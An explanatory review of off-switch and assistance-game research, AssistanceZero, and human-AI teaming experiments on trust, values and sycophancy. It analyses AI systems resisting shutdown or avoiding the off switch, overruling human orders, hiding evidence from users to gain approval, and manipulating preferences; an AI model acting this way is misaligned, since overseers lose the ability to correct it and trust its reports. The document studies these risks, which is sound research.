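In general, let G be the expected benefit from the good case (6 in the first example) and L the expected harm from the bad case (4.8). Deferring beats acting when the person's error rate, e, is below L/(G + L). This is the earlier formula for when approval is worth having, except that the machine now decides whether to ask. As the machine gets better at choosing actions, L shrinks, and so does the highest error rate at which it should still defer. Usage data on coding agents give some idea of how often people err when they approve actions.

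Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more general versions of these results. If the human is perfectly rational, the robot never gains by disabling the switch, and it strictly prefers to defer if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the robot is certain of the action's value, deferring is best only if she is perfectly rational. In between, they assume that the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the robot's next best choice is then:

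Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U. C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done by itself. The first term is large when the robot is unsure of U and her decisions depend strongly on it. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if her overrides had nothing to do with U.

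The paper assumes that the human errs mainly when little is at stake, which is a more favorable assumption than the constant error rate in the example. It also describes a case where deferring would be a mistake. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off, because the car has good information about what to do and the toddler has little idea when to press the button.

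In the paper's simulations, a robot created the most value when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. Making it more uncertain strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

Later papers relaxed some of these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allowed any pattern of beliefs and human errors and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human sends information about her preferences and the robot estimates her values from it. If she is not fully rational, the robot's uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for it to leave its switch alone.

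A more awkward limitation is that the robot can learn only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, find out whether the action is good, and then decide for itself. A coding agent often has other sources, because it can run tests or search the web.

### Wrong beliefs about the person

Whether the robot defers depends on what it believes about her values and her mistakes, and those beliefs can be wrong. In the second example above, suppose she errs 2 per cent of the time but the robot thinks she errs 10 per cent of the time. Deferring is actually worth about 9.3, but the robot calculates 8.5, which is less than the 8.9 for acting, so it acts.

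*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies such errors in a model where a human gives orders and a robot decides whether to follow them. Each possible action has a set of features, and its value is a weighted sum of them. Only the human knows the weights, and she sometimes orders the wrong action, more often when the mistake matters less. Each round is independent of the last. Most simulations used ten actions and ten features.

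If the robot's model is right, it does at least as well as a robot that always obeys, and better if the person is not perfectly rational, because it can recognize her mistakes. But it does better only by disobeying, and it disobeys more as it learns, until it follows only the orders that really are best. The person therefore has less and less control over the robot, even when everything works. She loses nothing by this if the robot has learned her values correctly, but she has no easy way to tell whether it has.

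A robot can wrongly overrule a person if its model of her preferences leaves out something she cares about. Suppose a coding agent models a programmer as caring only about speed and brevity, and it has written three versions of a function. One is fast and short, one is slow and long, and the third is halfway between them on both measures. She tells the agent to use the third because it is the only secure one. No weights on speed and brevity, positive or negative, rank that version above both others, so the agent can only explain her instruction as a mistake, and it overrules her. Observing more of her instructions won't help, because the agent's model doesn't include security.

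In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that obeyed blindly. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but eventually learned the right weights. Designers can therefore include anything a person might plausibly care about, though this doesn't help with values that nobody thought of.

A wrong assumption about how often the person errs did less damage to some robots than to others. One kind estimates the weights using only how well they explain her orders. Changing its assumption about her error rate scales all the estimated weights by the same factor, so the best action stays the same. The theoretically optimal robot also uses its prior beliefs about the weights. Its assumption about her errors determines how far her orders can shift those beliefs, so a wrong assumption can change its actions.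 The simpler robot is therefore safer in this respect, but only if her errors follow the pattern in the model, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people's errors don't.

They also suggest a way for the robot to detect that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys its first ten orders even if it disagrees with them. For each one, it checks whether it would have followed the order if that order were its only information about her. A robot with the right features nearly always would. If it often wouldn't, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this helped robots with missing features and did not hurt the others in the long run.

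Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studied errors in the machine's own code, with support from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). In Carey's main example, a safe action is worth 1 to the human. A risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its value to her is either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a sign error that makes it score the risky action at 2 + 52θ. The robot has the right prior belief about θ but doesn't know that its reward function might contain an error.

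The faulty robot scores the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever she orders and whatever it learns about θ. In 5 per cent of games she loses 50 as a result, an average of 2.5 per game, which she can't make up in the other games. An off switch changes nothing if the robot chooses whether to obey it, because her order to shut down gives the robot information about θ, and the mistake is in how the robot uses θ.

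She does better if the robot has to shut down when told. She can order the safe action and press the off switch if the robot disobeys, which gives her 0.9 on average. But if the robot can take a route on which the switch never becomes available, the faulty robot will take it. Carey tried rewarding the robot for shutting down, but then robots that worked properly shut down too, and nobody gained anything. He also tried compensating the robot for exactly what it expected to lose by shutting down. That worked if avoiding the switch left the robot slightly worse off, but failed if avoiding it brought even a trivial gain.

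Carey built these games to produce failures, so they aren't evidence of how common such errors are. They do show that the off-switch theorems protect people only from the kinds of error the machine already allows for. The test Milli and colleagues proposed for missing features partly addresses this, but Carey objects that a system protected against some errors will still resist correction when it has others. He prefers a shutdown mechanism that relies on one small, verified piece of code being right rather than on the machine's whole model of human values. That seems sensible for present systems, because their developers can't write down a reliable prior over what people want.

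### A helper that hides evidence

A machine could share the person's goal, know what kinds of mistakes she makes, and still do something she would object to. The confident robot from the earlier example has a 95 per cent chance that its action is worth +10 and a 5 per cent chance that it is worth −12. That robot could be a coding agent that can include an alarming but weak warning in its report to the programmer or leave it out.

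If she sees the warning, she refuses 20 per cent of good actions and allows 40 per cent of bad ones. If she doesn't, she refuses only 2 per cent of good actions but allows 60 per cent of bad ones. Asking her and showing the warning is worth 9.5 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 7.36. Asking her and hiding it is worth 9.5 × 0.98 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 8.95, slightly more than the 8.9 from not asking at all. So the agent does best by asking for her approval and hiding the warning.

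These numbers are invented, and the effect depends on her overreacting to the warning. Seeing it could only improve the decision of someone who gave it its proper weight. But people overreact to some evidence and ignore other evidence, so a helper with an accurate model of its user could find many similar opportunities. She would still be in the loop, and her approval rate would look good.

*Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) warns that an AI system rewarded for the long-run results of working with people might learn to steer them by withholding information or encouraging scepticism. It cites *Observation interference in partially observable assistance games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024), which is about games in which the players see only part of what is going on. Developers could forbid an assistant to hide evidence, though this would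 make results somewhat worse in cases like the one above. The ban is probably still worthwhile, because an assistant with a slightly wrong idea of a person's values would hide evidence too, and the person would then have no way to tell.

### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers could only solve very small assistance games, because the robot has to keep track of every goal the person might have and plan for all of them. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed for exact solutions by using the fact that the human has all the robot's information and more. The method also allowed for humans who aren't rational. Even so, the games solved in those years had fewer than 20 possible goals.

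Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, solved a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 places, each holding one of ten types of block (counting air). She can see a blueprint of the house, but the assistant can't. Both can move, place blocks and break them. The pair gains one point for each correct placement or removal and loses one for each incorrect one. The blueprints came from houses that people had designed in an earlier study, and the researchers tested the assistant on houses that were not used in training.

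Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but they note that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because such an assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

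AssistanceZero separates working out what the person wants from deciding what to do about it. It adapts AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by looking ahead through possible moves. AlphaZero knows the rules and can tell who has won. An assistant knows neither what the person will do next nor how many points a block will earn, so AssistanceZero has to predict both:

1. A neural network takes in the history of the game so far. It predicts which block belongs at each place in the finished house and what the person will do next. It also suggests promising actions for the assistant and estimates the points still to come.
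2. The program simulates a possible future. It picks an action for the assistant, favouring actions that have scored well or that it has rarely tried, and draws the person's action from the network's prediction. It scores the result by averaging over the houses that she might be building.
3. When the simulation reaches a situation the program hasn't considered before, the network estimates its value, and the program uses this to update its estimates for the actions that led there.
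4. After many simulations, the assistant chooses among its actions, favouring those the search tried most.
5. After a batch of play, training adjusts the network. Its suggested actions move towards those the search preferred, and its predictions move towards the real house, the person's real actions and the points the pair actually scored. A further term stops its predictions about houses from swinging too far towards the most recent ones.

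Training takes far more games than people could play, so the researchers needed a simulated person. They recorded five people playing 18 games, half of them with a human helper, and compared eight models. Two models that only tried to score as many points as possible built much faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted well but built too slowly. The researchers chose a model that combines imitation with planning. Assistants trained with the point-seeking models did worst overall. This is some evidence that a wrong model of the person matters in practice, as well as in Carey's and Milli's constructed examples.

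For comparison, the team trained two assistants the way companies train language models. One learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict a builder's next action, much as an autocomplete tool predicts code. The other started from that model and then learned to imitate the human helper. The table shows how each did with the chosen simulated person.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the simulated person placed or broke | Share of house built by assistant |
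|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a separate comparison that used a simpler simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house, and the best version of PPO built 7 per cent.

Sixteen people then each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying orders. They weren't told which assistant was which. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, against 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When somebody broke one or two wrong blocks, it often then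 broke the others like them.

This is good evidence that assistance games can work well beyond toy problems, and that a machine can learn a lot from a single correction. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the points came from an exact blueprint, wrong blocks were easy to remove, and the team didn't test whether the assistant would accept being stopped. Ratings of single moves make little sense in this game, so the team also didn't compare the assistant with the full method that companies use for language models, which adds training on people's ratings.

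AssistanceZero places blocks without asking permission. The person works alongside it and corrects it afterwards, so in the terms of the weapons debate she is "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". An assistance game doesn't require a person to approve the machine's actions, but it gives the machine a reason to seek her input when that input is worth more than the delay. Here mistakes did little harm, so it was usually better for AssistanceZero to build and then observe her response.

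Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train language models this way. One language model would play a user with a task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. For coding, they suggest using tests that the simulated user can't see. The assistant would then be rewarded for fixing a bug that she hadn't noticed, whereas training on her approval rewards code with bugs she misses. That is an improvement, but only for what the tests cover. Somebody still has to specify what people want by writing the tests or instructing the judge, but now does so when designing the training game rather than when rewarding each answer.

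### When the reward depends on the history

An assistance game keeps θ fixed, so the machine's task is to discover what the person already wants. Robots that learn how a teammate weighs competing goals rely on a similar assumption. Chen and colleagues think this is too static for people who work with AI over weeks or months, because what counts as good help changes with the history between the person and the AI. In their example, a developer at first accepts a coding assistant's suggestions quickly. After some bad ones, she wants explanations and checks everything, then relaxes when the assistant proves reliable again.

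Their criticism is mainly of the usual training methods, which learn a function r(x, y) that scores an output y given an input x, and then train the model to score well. They propose scoring the whole course of the interaction:

maximise E[ Σₜ r*(xₜ, aₜ^H, aₜ^AI; τ₍<ₜ₎) ]

At step t, xₜ is the situation, aₜ^H and aₜ^AI are the person's and the AI's actions, and τ₍<ₜ₎ is the history of their earlier interactions. The reward r* now depends on the person's actions as well as the AI's, and on that history. Suppose the assistant can either write code immediately, which the developer values at 5, or ask a clarifying question first, which she values at 3. Suppose also that the immediate code leads her to rely on a misunderstanding, making the next step worth only 2, while the question makes it worth 6. Asking then has the higher total value, 9 compared with 7, but training on her immediate preference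 would teach the assistant not to ask.

This is mathematically closer to the assistance game than it looks. The game already adds up rewards over time and depends on both players' actions, and a modeller can include the history in the state. The real difference is the claim that preferences emerge through the interaction. If the assistant helps to shape what the developer wants, it can raise its score by changing her instead of helping her, for example by getting her used to sloppy code. The assistance game rules this out by assuming that θ is fixed. Without that assumption, somebody has to decide which changes in her preferences count as improvements, because the formula doesn't define them.

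The proposal is also much less developed than the models above. It came out of a two-day workshop in September 2025, where 70 researchers from machine learning and the social sciences discussed how people and AI could complement each other. Nobody has specified r* or trained a system on it, and the participants' most common complaint was that the field lacks a theory of how people and AI interact. The danger of manipulation, which Chen and colleagues see as a reason to do the research, is at least as good a reason not to train products on such a reward yet.

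They write that aligning AI with the people who work with it complements the alignment of autonomous systems but does not replace it. An agent that works through the night produces a long history with almost no human actions in it, and for most of that time its behaviour depends on the goals it already had when the person left.

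## Experiments on human-machine teams whose values differ

In an assistance game, the person and the machine share one goal, so they conflict only when one of them lacks information or makes a mistake. Developers of real products choose what to optimise before they know who the user will be, so the product's objective often differs from the user's. Some researchers have studied how such differences affect a team by pairing people with machines that weigh things differently than they do.

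These experiments measure trust, reliance and team performance, which are easy to confuse. Trust is a person's attitude that the machine will help her achieve her goals. Reliance is how far she acts on the machine's output, and team performance is how well the task turns out. A person can trust a machine that gives bad advice, or distrust it and do well by ignoring it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which studies how people check language models' answers in real conversations, distinguishes trust from reliance. It also cites evidence that explanations can make people rely on AI more without improving their decisions.

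Until recently, there was little research on teams whose members have conflicting goals. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) points out that most of the literature on trust in AI assumes a shared goal.

### A search for gunmen

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, modelled a military search in which a soldier goes through a town building by building, looking for gunmen. At each building, a robot recommends either going straight in or using an armoured vehicle, which protects the soldier but takes time to deploy. The person playing the soldier makes the decision, so she is in the loop at every building. She and the robot both aim to protect the soldier's health and to finish quickly, but they can weigh these aims differently.

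Each of them scores an action with the same formula:

R(a, D) = −w_h · h(a, D) − w_c · c(a)

Here a is 1 for using the vehicle and 0 for going in without it, and D is 1 if there is a gunman inside and 0 if there isn't. The health penalty h is 10 if the soldier meets a gunman unprotected, and otherwise 0. The time penalty c is 10 for using the vehicle and 0 for going without it. The weights w_h and w_c set how much health and time matter, and add up to 1. The person and the robot each have their own pair of weights, and the difference between the pairs is a simple form of value misalignment.

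The model treats the person's trust, t, as a number between 0 and 1, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters α and β. Its average is α/(α + β). After building i, the parameters change as follows:

αᵢ = αᵢ₋₁ + Pᵢ · vˢ

βᵢ = βᵢ₋₁ + (1 − Pᵢ) · vᶠ

Pᵢ is 1 if the advice succeeded and 0 if it failed. Advice succeeds if, given what was actually in the building, following it was at least as good for the person as doing the opposite. The numbers vˢ and vᶠ set how much a success or a failure changes her trust, and they differ from person to person.

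She follows the advice with probability t + (1 − t)p, where p is the probability that she would have picked the same action without it. When she chooses for herself, she usually picks the action with the higher expected reward under her own weights, but the model allows for mistakes.

The robot doesn't know her weight on health, so it starts with a belief b(w) about each possible weight w and updates that belief after each decision:

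- If she follows the advice, the new b(w) is proportional to [t + (1 − t)p_w] × b(w).
- If she refuses it, the new b(w) is proportional to (1 − t)(1 − p_w) × b(w).

Here p_w is the value p would have if her weight were w. An adaptive robot then sets its own weight on health to the average of this belief.

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a gunman, her trust is 0.5, and the robot thinks her weight on health is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. Its average estimate is 0.7, which is low enough for it to recommend going in unprotected. If she refuses, the probability that her weight is 0.9 jumps to about 97 per cent, because somebody with a weight of 0.5 would hardly ever refuse. The robot's estimate rises to 0.89, and it starts recommending the vehicle. (These figures use the rate of human error from the paper's simulations.)

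If she follows the advice, the robot learns less, and the probability it assigns to 0.9 falls to 37 per cent. If her trust had been 0.9, that probability would have fallen only to 48 per cent, because she would probably have followed the advice whatever her values were. The more people trust a robot, the less it learns from their approval. This model accounts for that, provided that its estimate of their trust is right.

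### Good advice that looks bad

The example below uses the paper's costs to work out when the robot's advice will seem right to the person. It simplifies the paper's model by leaving out a drone's scan of each building and the robot's planning for how its advice will affect her later trust.

Suppose she puts a weight of 0.9 on health and the robot puts 0.5. For her, the penalty is 0.9 × 10 = 9 for meeting a gunman unprotected and 0.1 × 10 = 1 for using the vehicle, so she would want the vehicle whenever the chance of a gunman is above 1 in 9. For the robot, both penalties are 5. Because the vehicle's penalty is certain and the gunman is only a possibility, the robot always recommends going in unprotected.

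Afterwards, she judges the advice by what was in the building. If the building was empty, the advice saved time and she counts it as right. This happens 70 per cent of the time at a threat level of 0.3, but only 30 per cent of the time at 0.7.

If the robot uses her weight of 0.9, it recommends the vehicle at both threat levels. But at a threat level of 0.3, 70 per cent of the buildings turn out to be empty, and using the vehicle looks like a waste of time.

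| Threat level | Robot's weight on health | Robot's advice | How often the advice looks right to her | Average cost to her of following it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | Go in unprotected | 70% | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | Use the vehicle | 30% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | Go in unprotected | 30% | 6.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | Use the vehicle | 70% | 1 |

At the lower threat level, the robot that shares her values gives much better advice by her own standards but earns much less trust. If she starts with α = β = 2, and each success or failure adds 1, her average trust after 40 buildings is 0.32 in that robot and 0.68 in the other.

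This result depends on the assumption that people judge advice by its outcome and ignore the odds, which they don't always do. For example, few drivers regret wearing a seat belt after a journey without a crash. But a seat belt takes only a second to fasten, and someone who has waited for an armoured vehicle outside ten empty buildings might well lose patience with whoever recommended waiting.

### Risk in the simulation

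Bhat and colleagues ran the full model with simulated people whose trust parameters came from an earlier study of real people. At a threat level of 0.3, trust at the end of the mission depended relatively little on whether the weights matched. At 0.7, pairing a cautious person with a bold robot, or the reverse, could leave trust very low. As in the example above, trust was also generally low when the person and the robot were both extremely cautious, even though their values matched.

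They then compared an adaptive robot with one whose weight on health stayed at 0.5. The two robots showed no clear difference with simulated people who put less than half the weight on health, because the fixed robot already recommended what those people would have chosen. With those who cared more about health, the fixed robot lost trust as the threat level rose, while the adaptive robot kept it.

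From this, the paper concludes that value alignment is necessary for trust only when the risk is high. That is a fair conclusion about trust, but misaligned values can still do harm when the threat level is low. In the worked example, the mismatched robot's advice at the lower threat level led to losses nearly three times as large as necessary, yet the person approved of it most of the time and had little chance of noticing that it was bad.

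A robot that matches an extremely cautious person's values can lose her trust, so Bhat and colleagues also suggest looking for a middle ground between full alignment and none. This could make sense if she would otherwise stop listening to the robot. But the robot would then be giving her worse advice, by her own standards, to keep her approval. It seems better to first try showing her the odds and explaining why the vehicle was worth using in an empty building.

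### Two experiments with people

The same four researchers tested their robots on a total of 54 students at the University of Michigan, in two experiments described in Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*. The paper with the simulation also reports the second experiment, so it adds no participants. The students played the search as a video game. They lost 5 points of health if they met a gunman unprotected, and the vehicle took about 15 seconds to deploy. After each building, they moved a slider to report how much they trusted the robot's recommendations.

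Each student played three missions of 40 buildings, with a different robot each time. One robot had fixed weights and assumed the student shared them. Another learned the student's weights but used them only to predict her trust and choices, and still based its advice on its own weights. The third learned the student's weights and adopted them.

In the first experiment, with 30 students, the robots started with a good estimate of what the students wanted, based on data from earlier players. Most people put health first, so the robots had little left to learn. Average trust was 0.73 in the fixed robot, 0.71 in the one that learned but kept its own weights, and 0.72 in the adaptive one. The students said they would be less willing to rely on the adaptive robot than on the fixed one, with average scores of 3.70 and 4.34 on a seven-point scale. Bhat and colleagues suggest that small changes in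 the adaptive robot's advice made it seem less predictable. They didn't test this explanation, but it is plausible.

In the second experiment, with 24 students, learning started from a uniform prior, which treats every possible weight as equally likely. Adapting made a large difference to almost every measure except performance.

| Average result in the second experiment | Fixed robot | Learns her weights, keeps its own | Learns and adopts her weights |
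|---|---|---|---|
| Trust during the mission (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Willingness to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Workload | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The students also felt they performed better with the adaptive robot and found it less frustrating. The study scored team performance by combining the percentages of health and time left, using the weights each student had reported before the mission. The differences in this score between the robots were not statistically significant.

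Bhat and colleagues say objective performance stayed the same, which is a little too strong. The scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 14 to 19 points, so an experiment with 24 people could easily have missed a real difference of five points. But the adaptive robot had the lowest average performance in the first experiment and the highest in the second, and neither result was significant, so there is little reason to suspect that the experiments missed a large benefit.

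Performance might also have stayed the same because the students could usually make a good decision without the robot. The screen showed them the threat level from the drone's scan and the average search time with and without the vehicle, and they made similar choices whichever robot they had. The adaptive robot learned to recommend what they were going to do anyway. The rise from 28 to 36 recommendations followed therefore mostly reflects this agreement, and doesn't show that the robot influenced more of their decisions.

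The robots planned ahead for how their advice would affect trust, and the one that learned a student's weights without adopting them had the information to do this well. In principle, it could have won her trust with agreeable advice at some buildings, then used that trust to get her to follow advice that served its own weights at others. But students trusted it about as little as the robot that knew nothing about them. This is mildly reassuring, but it comes from a simple planner, 40 buildings and a person who could see the threat level for herself.

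### Similar values and trust

In the search game, the students had to judge the robot's values from its recommendations alone. In *More Similar Values, More Trust?* (Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman, 2021), software agents expressed their values in words. The 89 participants first filled in a standard questionnaire used to rank ten broad values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. Each participant then got advice from five agents about entering a building to save a hostage. One agent's advice reflected the person's two highest-ranked values, the next reflected the third and fourth, and so on down to the last two. All five agents said they had found traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear.

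After hearing from each agent, participants rated how similar its values were to theirs and how much they trusted it. Participants tended to put more trust in agents whose values they rated as more similar to their own, with a rank correlation of 0.46. More than 72 per cent of participants chose the agent that they had rated highest on both similarity and trust. Of the 55 people who explained their choice, 42 per cent mentioned shared values and 23 per cent mentioned balanced advice.

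But the experiment didn't manage to control how similar the agents seemed. Participants thought the agent with their third- and fourth-ranked values was more like them than the agent with their top two. Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that some values matter more in a hostage rescue than the questionnaire implied. Someone may generally care more about universalism than security, but still want to hear about security when there is gunpowder in the building. They also suggest, but didn't test, that some people may have read different values into the advice than the researchers intended.

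The result is therefore a correlation between people's opinions of how similar an agent was to them and how trustworthy it was. Perceived similarity may increase trust, as the researchers conclude. But people who trust an agent may also assume that it thinks as they do, or well-worded advice may improve both ratings. *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025) later found that simulated language-model agents with similar values also rated each other as more trustworthy. This could reflect descriptions of people in the models' training data.

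Nobody in the hostage study carried out a rescue, so the study provides no evidence about team performance. Since every agent supplied the same facts, it also can't show whether participants would have chosen a like-minded agent over a better-informed one.

### Advisers that share the reasons or the decision

In the search game, a person and a robot with the same weights and the same information will prefer the same action, but in everyday dilemmas people with the same values can disagree about what to do. Because language models can give a reason for every recommendation, experiments with them can separate agreement about values from agreement about actions.

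Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 2026) built three AI advisers for each of 121 participants, again using a questionnaire about values. Suppose someone who cares more about benevolence than achievement must choose between a friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. One adviser recommends the party because going shows that she cares. The second also recommends it, but because it will strengthen her reputation. The third recommends staying at home and argues that caring for a friend includes not overextending herself.

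Participants read eight dilemmas like this one and chose which adviser they would want to ask. In 40 per cent of cases they picked the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision, in 31 per cent the one that matched them on both, and in 29 per cent the one that matched only their decision. This suggests that people may sometimes prefer an adviser that argues for the other option in terms they accept over one that agrees with them.

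Park and colleagues inferred participants' preferred decisions from the questionnaire and didn't build the advisers from what participants would actually choose, so some people may have picked the "opposing" adviser because it recommended what they already wanted to do.

Participants then considered new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job candidates, and could refuse all three advisers. They no longer preferred the adviser that shared only their reasons. They refused every adviser in 12 per cent of cases when they would only consult the AI, 27 per cent when it would draft a message for review and 38 per cent when it would act for them. The comparison between consulting and acting is the most informative because both questions used the same six tasks. Participants who let an adviser act chose each of the three about a third of the time.

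Many people therefore seem to object to the AI acting for them even if it shares their values. That would be sensible, since an agent with the right values can still make mistakes, and nobody checks its work before it acts. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the study didn't measure how people would use such an agent or how well it would do the tasks.

### Agreement, accuracy and results

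*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) comes closer to measuring trust and performance separately. The study tested one language model under four conditions. In the "objective" condition, the model was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement. In two "sycophantic" conditions, it was told to flatter and agree to different degrees, and in the baseline it had no such instructions. This tests agreement with the user, which is related to sharing the user's values but easier to fake.

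In a benchmark where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the correct answer 82 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the baseline and 9 per cent for the most sycophantic version. On ordinary knowledge questions without such pressure, all four versions were about equally accurate.

The researchers then asked 200 people to each discuss contested policies with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.73 in the objective version and 4.26 in the baseline. People also found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. The most sycophantic version gave in to nearly every wrong answer on the benchmark, but the researchers found no significant difference in trust between it and the baseline.

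In a separate experiment, 198 people wrote two emails, got feedback from one of the versions and revised their drafts. Those with the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those with the mildly sycophantic one. But the quality of the final emails, as graded by another language model, didn't differ detectably. The emails were fairly easy to write, so better feedback may not have been able to improve them much.

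The "gap" in the title compares different tasks and different people, since the accuracy results came from benchmarks, the trust results from policy discussions and the quality results from emails. The instructions also changed the objective version's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so its tone may have contributed to the loss of trust. Naveed and Fain acknowledge both problems, but their results are still a good reason not to substitute trust ratings for measurements of accuracy or performance.

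Other research on sycophancy is mixed. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers about 9 per cent higher in quality and had more trust in its abilities and morals. But agreeable advice doesn't always push people further the way they were already leaning. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 1,500 people on 30 kinds of decision. An ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's first inclination, but talking to it made people's choices less polarised on average. Perhaps users learned something from the other arguments it raised.

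### Do different values impede teamwork?

Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, list goal misalignment as one of six main risks to collaboration between people and AI. They add that keeping a human in the loop doesn't guarantee alignment, because the human may miss or reinforce the machine's biases. Their paper synthesizes existing literature, and they say the links they propose between the risks are largely untested.

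The experiments support the narrower claim that, when gunmen were common and the robot started without a good idea of what the person wanted, people trusted the robot less and had more work if it kept its own priorities. Neither experiment compared high and low risk, so the claim that misalignment matters less for trust at low risk comes only from the simulation. The experiments also did not show that misalignment made the team perform worse.

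It probably would in other settings. The students could protect themselves from bad advice because they could see the threat level and decide for themselves how much it mattered. If the screen had shown only a recommendation, they would have had to accept the robot's priorities or guess. Designers can provide the same protection by presenting the facts separately from the advice, at least where the relevant facts fit on a screen.

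Performance can also suffer when each side has to anticipate the other's actions. A study in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) gave robots either a right or a wrong idea of their human partner's attitude to risk. Games took longer when the robot had the wrong idea, and in simulated trials trust fell too. These results show how misjudging a partner's values can hurt a team, which is a different problem from having different values.

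*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review that calls for more research with people, cites an experiment in which a robot could override its human partner's preferences. Teams did better when the robot adapted to how cooperative the person was than when it simply obeyed.

### Why a like-minded machine can be wrong

A machine that shares a person's values can still do its job badly. Suppose the search robot has exactly her weight of 0.9 on health, but a faulty sensor makes it estimate a 5 per cent chance of a gunman in every building when the real chance is 30 per cent. It calculates an expected loss of 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 from going in unprotected, which is less than the loss of 1 from using the vehicle, so it recommends going in. She judges the advice right 70 per cent of the time, but following it gives her an average loss of 2.7 per building, compared with 1 if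 she always used the vehicle.

A robot with a working sensor and a weight of 0.5 on health would give exactly the same advice, so she couldn't tell the two apart from their recommendations. But they need different repairs, and teaching the first robot more about her values wouldn't help.

A machine that thinks as she does may make the same mistakes. The National Academies committee cites research suggesting that when a person and a machine tend to succeed and fail on the same cases, it doesn't matter how well her trust matches the machine's ability. If both are wrong about a building, she goes in whether or not she follows the machine's advice. The committee also warns that people may distrust a well-performing AI system because it acts on information they don't have. Better information is one of the main reasons to want a machine's advice, and it will sometimes lead even a like-minded machine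 to disagree with her.

### Values with one dial

In the search task, all the evidence that adapting to a person's values raises trust comes from 24 students at one university playing a video game. Losing points of health in a game is very different from being shot, so the students' weights may reflect how they like to play more than what they value. They also had only two actions to choose from and two objectives to balance.

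Reducing values to a single weight makes learning them much easier, but it also recreates the danger of leaving out relevant features, which Milli and colleagues found in their simulations of obedient and disobedient robots. Suppose the soldier leaves the armoured vehicle behind because it would terrify a family living in the building. The robot can interpret her choice only as a trade-off between health and time, so it infers that she cares less about her own safety than it had estimated, or that she made a mistake. If it adapts, it will start recommending more dangerous entries at buildings where no family lives.

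A better experiment would give the machine information that the person needs and can't get elsewhere, and vary the machine's values and accuracy independently. Researchers could then count how often people follow a machine that shares their values but has a bad sensor, and how often they reject an accurate machine with different values. They could also measure directly how much each mistake worsened the team's results.

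## Experiments on whether people and AI do better together

Most experiments on human-AI teams don't examine values. They measure how well people do a task with known right answers, such as spotting fake reviews or reading scans, with and without AI. Some also measure how well the AI does alone. There are now hundreds of these experiments. On average, people do better with AI than without it, but the pair does worse than the better of the two would have done alone.

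### Augmentation and synergy

Human augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy means that the pair does better than either one alone. If a person answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, the AI 80 per cent and the two together 70 per cent, the AI has augmented the person, but there is no synergy.

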